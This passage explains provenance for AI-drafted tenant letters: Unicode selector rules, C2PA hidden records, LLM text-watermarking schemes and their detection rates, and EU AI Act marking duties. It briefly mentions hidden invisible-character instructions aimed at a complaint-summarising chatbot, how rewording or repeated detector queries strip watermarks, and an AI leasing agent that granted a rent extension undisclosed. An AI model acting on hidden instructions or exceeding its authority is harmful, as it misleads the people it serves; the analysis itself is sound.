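On 16 March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed a stricter text in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*. It would define a variation sequence as exactly two characters, a suitable visible character or space followed by one selector. Any other selector would be "misplaced", and software should display it as a missing glyph, typically an empty box. All 10,000 selectors in the example letter would be misplaced, because the invisible character before them is not a suitable base for even the first one. The landlord would see several pages of boxes after the tenant's name.

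They made misplaced characters visible for security reasons. Invisible characters can hide information from a reader, and an attacker can use them to pass instructions to a chatbot. The risk matters to letting agents, since staff at Tsuman's company use AI to summarise long complaints. A complaint could look harmless on screen but contain hidden text that affects the summary.

In April the committee adopted a revised version of the proposal for Unicode 18.0, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026). The decision covers formal definitions of variation sequences and new guidance on the abuse of invisible characters, but no longer mentions the March proposal's general definition of misplaced invisible characters. Davis wanted stronger language on making misplaced selectors visible. Scherer replied that the working group had failed to agree on earlier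 drafts with stronger and broader wording because many awkward edge cases came up. Constable agreed that hidden characters were an important security problem, but considered it separate from the misunderstanding over C2PA.

C2PA's reading of the old rules was understandable, since the committee itself found fault with the text. The new definitions leave much less room for that reading, but C2PA has kept the method in version 2.4. The Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026) show that the committee was still making late changes to Unicode 18.0 at the end of July, including the removal of an entire script. The practical effect will depend on the companies that make phones, browsers and mail programs. If their products start to display stray selectors as boxes, few senders will want a hidden record in their letters.

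### The letter in ordinary use

Before sending a chatbot's draft, a tenant usually needs to add a name or address or correct a date. After any such change, the text no longer matches the provider's record. The record would remain usable only if the tenant made every change inside the chatbot and exported the final version, or finished the letter in software that could add a second record.

What happens next depends on the format and the programs involved, so the outcomes below are expectations based on the design rather than test results.

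**Email.** An attached PDF should arrive intact because mail systems normally deliver attachments byte for byte, but some security filters rebuild attachments, which would break the hash match. The body of an email is less reliable because a mail program may wrap long lines or add a footer such as "Sent from my phone", and the tenant may type a greeting above the letter. Each of these changes the text that the validator hashes. Most email is formatted like a web page, but C2PA's method for web pages offers little help because mail programs generally remove the type of script element that would hold the record.

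If the landlord's software adds its own hidden record to a reply that quotes the tenant's signed letter, the reply contains two hidden records. Encypher's library reports more than one in a text as an error.

Copying the words out of a PDF does not copy the record. With plain text, the hidden characters should be copied along with the letter. Encypher, which sells services built on this method, says they persist through copy and paste, but this depends on whether the receiving program keeps invisible characters. It also depends on what the person selects. A tenant who misses the end of the letter may not copy any of the record. A landlord who copies only the last paragraph may also copy the record, but it will not match the shorter text.

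A program might also drop or alter a few of the selectors. *c2pa_unstructured_text* offers an optional checksum so that software can reject a damaged record instead of decoding it wrongly, but the checksum is not part of the C2PA standard.

Letting agents and complaint bodies often ask people to paste text into a web form. A form with a 2,000-character limit has room for the letter's 1,500 visible characters but not for another 10,000 invisible ones that carry the credential, and the tenant probably wouldn't understand the error message. Other forms delete invisible characters as a security measure, and some older databases cannot store four-byte characters, which include 240 of the 256 variation selectors. Uploading the PDF is better if the website keeps the original file.

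**Printing and scanning.** Neither kind of record survives printing. A scan is a new file containing a picture of the page, and text recognition can recover only what was visible. The person who scans the letter could sign the new file, but that record would cover the scan and contain nothing from the chatbot's provider. The original record is also lost when someone takes a screenshot of the letter or combines the parties' documents into a single PDF court bundle with new page numbers. A tenant who wanted to rely on the record at a hearing would have to keep the original file and produce it separately.

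The landlord can therefore infer very little from a missing record. The tenant may have written the letter by hand, used a chatbot that does not sign its output, or pasted the text into a form. Removing a record on purpose is also easy, and both code libraries include a function that returns the text without it. A credential can help a sender show where a letter came from, but it is a poor way to detect deliberate concealment.

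### What a trusted record leaves open

If none of this goes wrong, the landlord opens the PDF in a validator and sees a trusted record from the chatbot's provider and confirmation that the file is unaltered. This is good evidence of which product generated the letter and when, but the letter still contains *Penhallow*.

The assertions could also be wrong. A certificate on the trust list identifies a signer an authority has accepted, but that signer's software can still record the wrong date or omit a step. Validation would detect changes made after signing, but not earlier mistakes.

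Under the principles in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the standard provides a way to check that provenance data belongs to the file, is correctly formed and has not been tampered with. It does not provide a value judgement about that data. C2PA also cautions in its 2025 paper that Content Credentials are not a cure-all for misinformation.

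## Watermarks in the choice of words

Printing a letter destroys its Content Credential, but a watermark for AI text depends only on the words, so a detector with the right key can still find it. The watermark adds no hidden or visible characters to the text, so it can also survive a scan, a screenshot or a web form as long as someone can recover the wording.

The idea dates from 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working at OpenAI. As Aaronson recalls in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the company's leaders decided against using it, mostly because they feared that customers would leave for a chatbot without a watermark. Google later put a similar scheme into Gemini. Anthropic announced one for Claude in August 2026, and OpenAI followed in October with its own method. OpenAI turns its watermark on by default only in the EU, so a letter ChatGPT drafted for the example tenant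 in England would probably not carry one.

### Picking a word with a secret key

A chatbot normally uses random numbers to pick each token according to the probabilities the model has calculated. A watermark replaces them with numbers that look random but that anyone with the key can recompute. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which the players use successive digits of pi instead of rolling a die. This doesn't change how the game plays, but someone who knows pi could study the moves afterwards and work out where they came from.

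The usual name for Aaronson's scheme is the Gumbel method, after a probability distribution that appears in one way of writing it. For each token of the letter, the software does the following:

1. It combines the secret key with the last few tokens, for example the last three, and computes a number r between 0 and 1 for every candidate.
2. It raises each candidate's r to the power 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gave that candidate.
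3. It picks the candidate with the largest result.

In symbols, the software picks the candidate i with the largest r_i^(1/p_i).

Suppose that after "I am writing to" the model gives "ask" and "request" a probability p of 0.5 each, and that the key produces r = 0.36 for "ask" and r = 0.81 for "request". The software raises each r to the power 1/p, which is 2 here, and gets 0.13 and 0.66. It picks "request" because that word has the higher result.

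When two candidates are equally probable, the one with the larger r always wins, but a less probable candidate needs a much larger r to win. If "ask" had a probability of 0.7 and an r of 0.5, its result would be 0.37. "Request", with a probability of 0.3, would need an r above 0.74 to beat it.

Over all possible keys, each candidate wins with exactly its probability p. *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), explains this as a race. Each candidate runs a distance of −ln r at speed p, and the first to finish becomes the next token. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the distances follow an exponential distribution, and a candidate's chance of finishing first is p. The first to finish is also the candidate with the largest r^(1/p).

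To check a letter, the detector recomputes r for each token in the letter from the key and the preceding tokens, then adds up the values of −ln(1 − r). "Request" scores −ln(0.19) = 1.66, whereas "ask" would have scored 0.45. The detector needs neither the tenant's prompt nor the model's probabilities. Aaronson considers detection without them the main technical problem that the scheme solved.

A token scores 1 on average in text without a watermark. In watermarked text, the average is 1.5 when two words are equally likely and 2.08 when four are. But if the model gives "2004" a probability of 99% after "section 213 of the Housing Act", the average is only about 1.05.

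Researchers measure this freedom of choice as entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when only one is. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, gives a proof that the watermark raises the expected score by at least 0.64 times the entropy. An even two-way choice has an entropy of 0.69, so the guaranteed increase is about 0.45, slightly below the actual increase of 0.5.

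### Scoring the example letter

Suppose the tenant's chatbot uses the plain Gumbel method. The letter has about 350 tokens, so without a watermark it would score 350 on average, with a standard deviation of √350, or 18.7. The detector's operator has to choose a false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts wrongly reported as marked. A rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 395, or 2.4 standard deviations above the average. This is higher than the 2.3 for a normal distribution because these scores have a slightly longer upper tail.

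The watermark adds more when the letter contains more real choices. For simplicity, we can treat some tokens as even two-way choices, worth 0.5 extra each, and all the others as forced by the context.

| Tokens that are even two-way choices | Average score added | In standard deviations | Chance of detection at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 52 | 2.8 | about 65% |
| 10% | about 17 | 0.9 | about 8% |

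The detector would miss most letters in the second row and about a third of those in the first. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the threshold to about 411, and the detector would then catch only about one in three letters in the first row.

The example letter may be closer to the second row than an ordinary essay would be, because the model has little choice about the tenant's name, the £1,200, the date of payment, the section numbers or set phrases such as "prescribed information". *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes low-entropy text such as computer code as particularly hard to watermark, and formulaic legal prose is somewhat similar.

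Claim (d) is an exception. The case name could have begun with many different surnames, so "Penhallow" probably carries more of the watermark than the correct reference to section 213. This doesn't help find invented cases, though, because a harmless opening phrase can carry just as much.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because the added score grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. But if 10% of the tokens offer a two-way choice, a letter would need about 2,200 tokens, or 1,650 words, to have a 50% chance of detection.

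Detection can also improve if the detector gives less weight to forced tokens, which contribute noise and almost no signal. The TextSeal detector can weight each token's score between 0.1 and 1 according to the token's entropy, which a second model estimates. With perfect estimates, this would raise the second row of the table from 0.9 to 2.8 standard deviations and the chance of detection from 8% to roughly 60%. The gain would be smaller in practice because the second model doesn't have the tenant's prompt.

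If a phrase such as "section 21 notice" appears four times, the same tokens follow the same context and receive the same r each time, so a score that was high by chance would count four times. To avoid this, the detector in the TextSeal2 paper scores each combination of context and token only once.

### Keeping the output varied

With the plain Gumbel method, the key and the preceding text determine every token. Two tenants who gave the chatbot exactly the same instructions would receive identical letters, and a tenant who asked for another version would get the first one again. The model can also fall into a loop, because a repeated phrase leads to the same next token each time. The newer schemes all try to restore some variety without losing too much of the watermark signal, and they differ mainly in how they do it.

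Google's SynthID-Text chooses each word through a tournament. The software first draws several candidates at random from the model's probabilities, for example "request", "ask", "ask" and "inform". The key gives each word a 0 or a 1 for the first round, and the higher number wins each match. If "ask" gets 0 and the other two words get 1, "request" and "inform" each beat an "ask". The key then gives them new numbers for the second round, and the winner goes into the letter. Ties are settled at random. The detector recomputes the numbers and tests whether the words in the text have more 1s than the half expected by chance. Because the candidates are drawn again each time, the same prompt can lead to different letters. Claude's watermark is a version of this scheme.

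OpenAI's textGrain limits how much the key can influence each choice. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the procedure formally. The software divides the vocabulary into blocks and uses the key to fill a table with random-looking scores, with one row for each block. It then spreads each block's probability across the columns, giving more to high-scoring cells while keeping the block's total unchanged. For each token, the software uses one column to pick a block and then picks a token from that block, using fresh random numbers for both picks. The limit on the key's influence, called the entropy budget, is the largest share of a token's entropy that the key may remove.

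Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's paper on the method, gave a simpler example in an interview with 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In his example, "warm" and "cold" are equally likely to follow "the weather today is very". Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, and with any one key the less favoured word can still appear. Under the plain Gumbel method, each key would make one of the two words certain.

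Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, keeps the Gumbel rule but varies the key. The provider holds a set of keyrings, each containing several keys, and the software picks one keyring at random for each request. Mistral tested between 1 and 64 keyrings, and with 16, two tenants who typed the same prompt would usually receive different letters. The detector has no record of which keyring the software used, so it has to account for all of them, and each extra keyring gives an unmarked text another chance to score highly by luck. An optional setting also mixes private random noise into the keyed numbers.

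Meta's first TextSeal switches between two keys at random for each token. This makes detection less efficient, because the detector has to average the scores from both keys when only one carries signal. With an even split between the keys, averaging halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2. TextSeal2 avoids this loss by merging the two keys into one set of numbers and adding fresh noise.

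### Detection rates in published tests

OpenAI's main figures are for passages about psychology. Its detector caught roughly 80% of them at 200 tokens and 95% at 400 tokens, with a target false-positive rate of 1% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). If the wording of the 350-token example letter were as free as in these passages, the detector would have around a 90% chance of catching it. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", which OpenAI attributes to the smaller choice of words. A letter that describes a dispute and cites statutes probably falls in between.

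A study for the European Commission (2026) assesses watermarks on criteria that include how consistent they are across purposes and subjects, how well they survive editing, and how hard they are to forge. The study calls existing techniques promising. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* is more cautious, describing text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

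Speed matters as well as wording. Providers can make a chatbot faster with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens at once and the main model checks them together. The main model replaces a token that it rejects, and these replacements can lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. They made up about a third of the text in Meta's experiments. The TextSeal2 paper compared several schemes on 200-token answers to general questions, at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1% and with the same amount of variety in the output:

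| Scheme | Detected, ordinary generation | Detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

With ordinary generation, three of the four are too close to separate, given margins of two to four percentage points. The differences are much larger with speculative decoding. textGrain reached 84% when Meta used OpenAI's own procedure for speculative decoding, but each round of checking then produced about 5% fewer tokens.

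In Meta's test, textGrain found a higher percentage of watermarks at a 0.1% false-positive rate than in OpenAI's test at 1%, even though allowing more false positives makes watermarks easier to detect. The two companies used different models and subjects, and perhaps different strength settings. So a percentage from one company's test is weak evidence of how a scheme would perform in another's, let alone on a tenant's letter.

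Mistral reports that its Keyrings scheme detected 91% to 95% of 256-token responses at a 0.1% false-positive rate, ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. OpenAI found that its own scheme, textGrain, matched or beat the other approaches it tried. An independent comparison would be more useful, since each company was testing its own scheme.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content*, six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. The newer models on Anthropic's list have no such warning.

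### What editing and translation do to the signal

Few people send a draft exactly as the chatbot wrote it. OpenAI tested how edits affect watermark detection by replacing words with synonyms in 400-token texts. 樊's interview article reports that detection fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced, and to 17% when 25% were replaced.

The drop is steep because each replaced word also affects the words after it. If the software computes r from the last three tokens, a single replacement changes the r of the new token and of the three that follow. When someone replaces 10% of tokens at random, about 66% keep their original r (0.9 to the power of 4). When they replace 25%, about 32% do. In the example letter with 30% two-way choices, the average added score would fall from 52 to 34 with 10% replaced and to 17 with 25% replaced. The chance of detection would fall from 65% to about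 29% and 7%, respectively.

The likely edits to the tenant's letter vary greatly in how much they weaken the watermark. Filling in a name, an address and a correct date affects the scores of a few tokens and the ones immediately after them. If an adviser strikes out claim (d), the letter loses only that sentence's contribution to the score. An adviser who rewrites the whole letter in plainer English may leave too little of the watermark to detect, even if all five claims stay the same.

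Translation can add or remove a watermark. If the tenant writes the letter in Polish and Claude translates it, Claude chooses every English word and the translation carries a full watermark, as Anthropic confirms, even though the facts and arguments are entirely the tenant's. If a chatbot writes the letter in English and the landlord has it translated by a tool that has no watermark, the translation contains none of the original tokens, so the pattern should disappear. In 2024 The Decoder reported that OpenAI's earlier detector, which was never released, worked well on paraphrased text but poorly on translated text. Judging by OpenAI's 2026 figures, even modest rewording can damage a watermark considerably.

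Proofreading leaves much less of a trace. If the tenant writes the letter and asks Claude to correct only the grammar and punctuation, the watermark can appear only in the corrections, and Anthropic warns that there may be too few to detect. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in its alert *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that a heavier edit could leave a detectable watermark, so a letter that is mostly the tenant's own writing could still test positive.

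Unmarked text in a long complaint can also dilute the signal. Suppose the tenant pastes the 350-token draft into 3,150 tokens of their own account of the tenancy. The added score is still 52 at most, but the standard deviation for the whole document is now 59, so the excess is only 0.9 standard deviations. TextSeal searches for marked passages instead of scoring the whole document, and Sander and Chang's team report confident detection when about a tenth of the document was marked. Searching many passages makes a false match more likely, so each passage needs stronger evidence than a single test would.

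Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show mathematically that heavy editing can make textGrain undetectable in cases where the plain Gumbel watermark would still be detectable. In their analysis, a text has n tokens, a fraction of about n^(−p) still carries the watermark, and the language model's uncertainty about each token shrinks as n^(−q). Here p measures how heavy the editing is and is unrelated to the word probabilities above. If the table has a fixed number of columns, textGrain is detectable only when p + q is below 1/2, while the Gumbel watermark is detectable when 2p + q is below 1. With q = 0.2, for example, the limits on p are 0.3 for textGrain and 0.4 for Gumbel.

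A detector that adds up scores, like the one in the worked example, fails at the same point for both schemes. Only a more elaborate test can find the Gumbel watermark beyond that point. The theorem also describes what happens as texts become very long, so it is a weak guide to a one-page letter.

### The dispute over quality

Anthropic's announcement provoked complaints that a watermark must make the writing worse. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and that a chatbot should always choose the most precise word. 404 Media objected that Anthropic applies a double standard by treating code as needing an exact output while describing different words in prose as "equally good".

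Gruber's post describes a different kind of watermark from Claude's. In the scheme he explains, the key sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token, and the software makes the green words more likely. This changes the model's probabilities, and the TextSeal paper agrees that it can degrade the text. Claude's scheme and the Gumbel method leave the probabilities unchanged when averaged over all keys. The software engineer Sean Goedecke likewise replies to critics that the watermark only replaces randomness the chatbot was already using.

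In a second post, Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber accepted that the probabilities might stay the same but still expected slightly worse prose. He reasoned that chatbots use randomness because it improves their writing, whereas the watermark uses it for another purpose. Aaronson answers that a user cannot tell keyed numbers from truly random ones, and that the unmarked text was also just one of many versions the model could have produced. Aaronson has the stronger argument, because randomness improves the prose by letting less probable words through at the right rate, and that rate doesn't depend on where the numbers come from. Ordinary chatbots generally get their random numbers from a formula anyway.

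The guarantee applies to each token separately, so a whole letter can still differ from what the model would normally write if a short phrase recurs and produces the same keyed numbers again. Providers can fix this by choosing the next token normally whenever a phrase repeats. Sander and Chang's team did not do so in their main tests because repeated phrases were rare.

The tests so far have found no loss of quality:

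- Google DeepMind put the SynthID-Text watermark on part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.
- Anthropic saw no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests, but its explanation gives no figures.
- OpenAI found no practically meaningful drop in its Astra model's results on several benchmarks.
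- Meta's first TextSeal paper reports 6,000 human comparisons in five languages, with no perceptible difference, and similar accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

Mistral also found no significant difference. All of these companies were testing watermarks that they had built or planned to use. The benchmarks mostly measure whether an answer is right, so they are poor evidence about style. The human comparisons are more relevant to Gruber's complaint, and together with the mathematics they suggest that a watermark is unlikely to have a noticeable effect on an ordinary letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the marginal cost of marking all of Claude's output at zero.

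The critics are right that a single word can matter a great deal. Claim (c) in the example letter has "allows" where "requires" would be right. If the model had given the two words equal probability, the chance of the wrong word would have been 50% whether the choice was made with a watermark's key or with an ordinary chatbot's random number. The tenant would do better with a model that gave "requires" a probability close to 100%, and a watermark would then have almost no effect on the choice.

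## The duty to mark AI text and what a detected mark proves

Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking text in 2026 to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The article requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, to mark the text, images, audio and video those systems generate. Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI in their work, have a separate duty to label some AI content openly.

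The example tenancy is in England, outside the EU, so whether the letter carries a mark depends on how each provider has chosen to comply.

### How Article 50 applies to letters

Providers must mark generated text in a form that software can read and must make the mark detectable. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that adds a watermark but offers no means of finding it has not complied. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act.

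The marking duty does not apply when AI only does standard editing or does not substantially change the user's text. The Commission's examples of exempt work include grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation. Summaries and rewrites that change the style, structure and meaning need a mark. In the EU, a chatbot that composed the example letter from a few instructions would have to mark it, but one that only corrected the tenant's spelling would not.

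The duty to label text openly is much narrower. It covers text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The guidelines give private correspondence, including letters for professional purposes, as an example of text that does not count as published, so neither a tenant nor a letting agent has to label an AI-drafted letter. The tenant is also exempt because the Act places no deployer duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A landlord probably couldn't rely on this personal-use exemption, since the Commission treats any activity that brings a regular economic benefit as professional.

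A letting agent in the EU that posted an AI-written guide to eviction law on its website might well have to label it as AI-generated. The agent could avoid the label if a person with relevant knowledge reviewed the guide and someone took editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least include fact-checking. A letter needs no label, so its sender doesn't have this incentive to check the facts.

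A different part of Article 50 covers AI agents that write to people on their own. Providers must design them to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. The North Carolina AI leasing agent that granted a rent extension sent its email without the usual AI label. A provider whose agent did this in the EU could be in breach. Disclosure might have prompted the tenant to ask the landlord to confirm the extension. The email would not have needed this disclosure if a member of staff had properly reviewed the agent's draft and sent it.

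### Dates, fines and territory

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. The example letter is dated 12 October, so an older chatbot could lawfully have produced it without a mark even in the EU.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 50, as restated in the European Commission's guidelines, is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. Anyone who thinks a provider has broken the rules can complain to the national supervisory authority.

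Providers based outside the EU must comply with the EU AI Act if they offer their systems there or if people use the output there. The Act does not require them to mark a letter just because someone in England might want to check it. California's AI Transparency Act, as enacted in 2024, does not fill this gap because it covers images, video and audio but not text.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 does not specify a method of marking. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. A provider that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 50 and convince the authorities that its own method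 is adequate.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission's list. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI are not on the list.

The Code requires a watermark on free-form text, meaning plain text outside any file format, if it is longer than 200 tokens. The example letter is about 350 tokens, which is over this limit. The Code exempts "very short text", which *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, interprets as anything under 200 tokens, so a two-sentence email from a tenant about a broken boiler would need no mark.

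One layer of marking is enough for free-form text, because the Code treats such text as unable to carry metadata. Text inside a PDF or Word file needs two layers, a watermark and digitally signed metadata such as a Content Credential. A letter that a tenant in the EU downloaded from a chatbot as a PDF should carry both, but if the tenant copied the words into an email, only the watermark would go with them.

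A watermark alone is enough to meet the EU's marking duty for plain text, which also weakens Constable and Hadley's suggestion that the duty might explain the urgency behind C2PA's invisible characters.

Providers that sign the Code must test whether their marks survive common changes, including word substitution, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning. The Code specifies "low error rates" but gives no figure, and it requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible. A provider could therefore comply with a watermark that often disappears when a tenant rewords a letter.

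Another problem is that a landlord rarely knows which chatbot a tenant used, and each provider's detector looks only for that provider's mark. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They can do this in several ways:

- a standard connection that sends a text to the right provider's detector
- a publicly readable signpost in the text that identifies which detector to use
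- a shared detector that a group of providers runs and others can join
- any other arrangement that works comparably well.

### Which letters carry a mark

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have taken different approaches, which affects letters written in England.

Anthropic applies Claude's watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. Anthropic may change this later. The watermark also appears when people use supported Claude models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, so text from Amazon's services can be marked even though Amazon is not on the list of signatories.

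On 6 October, Rijo reported that OpenAI would start marking ChatGPT's text within weeks, beginning in the EU, and that developers who build products on OpenAI's models could already opt in. Letters from a tenancy advice website in England that uses one of these models may therefore or may not carry a mark, depending on whether its developer opted in.

Google already marks most of the text its AI generates, according to the Australian magazine Information Age.

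For the example letter, this leads to the following:

| Tool the tenant used on 12 October | Watermark in the letter? | Can the landlord test the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with a model launched since 2 August | Yes | No |
| Gemini | Probably | No |
| ChatGPT in England | Probably not | No |
| Another company's product built on an OpenAI model | Only if the developer opted in | No |

### Who can use the detectors

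The last column is the same throughout because providers have not opened their text detectors to the public. Under the European Commission's guidelines, people who might be exposed to AI content should have a way to check it, which seems to include a landlord who receives a letter. The Code makes an exception for free-form text because detection results are less reliable for it and could mislead people. Providers may limit detector access to verified experts with a legitimate need until better detectors become standard.

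The Code's examples of such experts are regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, organisations that flag illegal content, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention courts, tribunals, tenants or landlords.

Anthropic's detector is in private preview for similar groups. It is also open to selected companies that need to check their own Claude output for marks, but that wouldn't help a letting agent investigate a tenant's letter. The list includes civil society groups in the EU, so a housing charity in England might not qualify. A university housing clinic like the one in Sussex might have a better chance because it is part of an educational organisation.

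樊 reports that OpenAI gives access only to researchers and professional organisations it has vetted. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public checking tool that accepts images and audio. Google's public checker in Gemini accepts images, video and audio but not pasted text, according to the editing company Vappingo. Google has published its text-watermarking software, but a landlord who downloads it does not have the settings Gemini uses.

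Security is another reason to restrict access to the detector. A sender who could test a letter without limit could keep changing words until the detector no longer found the mark. The Code lets providers protect a detector where uncontrolled access might weaken the watermark.

A tribunal that wanted a test would have to apply for access itself or ask an expert who already had it. The Code requires providers to supply a signed copy of a detection result on request, with the time of the test and a hash of the text. The tribunal could use the hash to confirm that the result belonged to the letter in front of it, but only if the text in the hearing bundle matched the tested text exactly. One misread character in a scanned copy would make the check fail.

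Landlords can check files more easily, because Anthropic has a free public tool that looks for Claude's Content Credentials.

### What a result says about 1,000 letters

This example estimates how reliable a test result would be for someone with access to the test. It assumes 1,000 letters of 400 tokens each, of which 300 came from a chatbot that marks its text and 700 were written by people without AI. The figure of 300 is illustrative. The detection rates are OpenAI's for 400-token texts, which are 92% without edits, 66% with 10% of the words replaced and 17% with 25% replaced. The false-positive rate is 1%.

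| Words changed | AI letters flagged | Human letters flagged | Flagged letters that are AI | Unflagged letters that are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 276 | 7 | 98% | 3% |
| 10% | 198 | 7 | 97% | 13% |
| 25% | 51 | 7 | 88% | 26% |

A flag is fairly strong evidence of AI drafting in all three rows, but the absence of a flag is good evidence against it only for unedited letters. In the bottom row, 249 of the 942 unflagged letters are AI-drafted, so a negative result lowers the chance that a letter came from AI only from 30% to about 26%.

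The result also depends on how many people use a chatbot that marks its text. If s is their share of the letters, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged letter is AI-drafted is:

s × d ÷ (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

If only 50 of the 1,000 letters came from a chatbot that marks its text, and nobody had edited them, the detector would correctly flag 46 and wrongly flag nine or ten human letters, so 83% of its flags would be right. If a quarter of the words in those 50 letters were changed, it would flag only eight or nine of them, and a flagged letter would be slightly more likely to come from a person than from the chatbot. The low share of marked letters in this example is relevant to England, where ordinary ChatGPT letters probably carry no mark.

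Unmarked AI letters also make a negative result less useful. If 300 of the other 700 letters came from chatbots that don't mark their text, about 45% of the letters that tested negative would be AI-drafted, even without any edits.

Using several detectors also increases false alarms. If six providers' detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human letters, and their errors were independent, about 5.9% of human letters would be flagged by at least one detector, or 41 of the 700 instead of seven. A shared detector would need a stricter threshold for each provider's mark to prevent this, and would then miss more marked letters. A signpost to the right detector would avoid the extra false alarms.

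These calculations may overstate how well the detector works, since a very formulaic letter had only an 8% chance of detection in the worked example for the plain Gumbel watermark. At that rate, the detector would find 24 of the 300 AI letters and still flag seven human-written ones, so nearly a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

### Drafted, edited or translated

Even a correct flag does not show whether the chatbot wrote the text or edited it. Anthropic states that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A tenant might have typed one line and let the chatbot write the rest, or written three pages and asked it to improve the style.

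Under the Code, a provider's detector may report how much of a text is AI-generated and where the changes are. OpenAI's documents rule out using its watermark to judge that proportion. Xiang Li told 樊 that a watermark is a starting point for checking where text came from.

This affects tenants who write in a second language more than most. A letter that a tenant writes in Polish and translates with Claude carries a full watermark, although the law does not require a mark on a translation. A landlord who saw the test result could easily conclude that a chatbot had made up the complaint.

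Of the 300 AI letters in the calculation, perhaps 60 are translations of letters that tenants wrote themselves. If the letters were left unedited, the detector would flag about 276 of them, including about 55 translations, and its results would not distinguish the translations from the rest. Those 55 flags would be correct, but a landlord would be wrong to treat them as evidence that the tenants did not write the letters.

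Businesses have the same problem. Communications staff who use Claude only to tidy or translate a press release could end up with an AI mark on it, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out. They can usually explain to a colleague or client how they wrote the release, but a tenant may never learn that someone tested the letter. Keeping the Polish original would help the tenant show who wrote the letter if the landlord raised the matter.

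A mark also does not identify the user. If both the tenant and an adviser worked on the letter, the detector cannot show which of them used the chatbot or what the prompt said. The landlord could not tell from the mark whether the tenant had asked for a supporting case or the chatbot had added *Penhallow* unprompted.

A flag also has no bearing on whether the five claims are correct. Similarly, the European Commission states in its guidelines that an AI mark should not affect the decision on whether online content is illegal.

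### Detectors that need no key

A landlord without access to a provider's detector may use software such as Pangram, which looks for typical features of AI writing instead of a watermark. According to Anthropic, these features include the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of "quietly". Shepperson's warning signs for landlords, such as a sudden change in style, are a manual version of the same approach.

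The main advantage of such software is that it could in principle flag a ChatGPT letter from England that has no watermark, or one from a company that has not signed the Code.

The Code calls this forensic detection. When the European Commission published the Code in June 2026, its drafters did not consider the technique mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Providers may offer it as an addition, for example to find text that has lost its mark, and may restrict the results to verified experts. The drafters' judgement applies to the technique in general, not to Pangram or any other particular product, and some products may perform much better than others.

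A provider can calculate how often a letter written without AI will score highly by chance on its watermark detector, because the writer's word choices don't depend on the watermark's secret key. This false positive rate should be about the same for a solicitor and for a tenant who is still learning English. A keyless detector compares a letter with patterns in earlier AI and human writing, so its false positive rate can vary with the kind of letter and the writer, and its makers can only measure the rate on samples.

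Housing letters are difficult to classify because people often copy formal wording from the same templates that chatbots learn from. Suppose a product wrongly flags 1% of human essays but 5% of human letters about deposits. Among the 700 people who wrote their own letters, it would wrongly flag 35 instead of seven. The 1% figure on the product's website could therefore mislead the landlord, even if it is accurate for essays.

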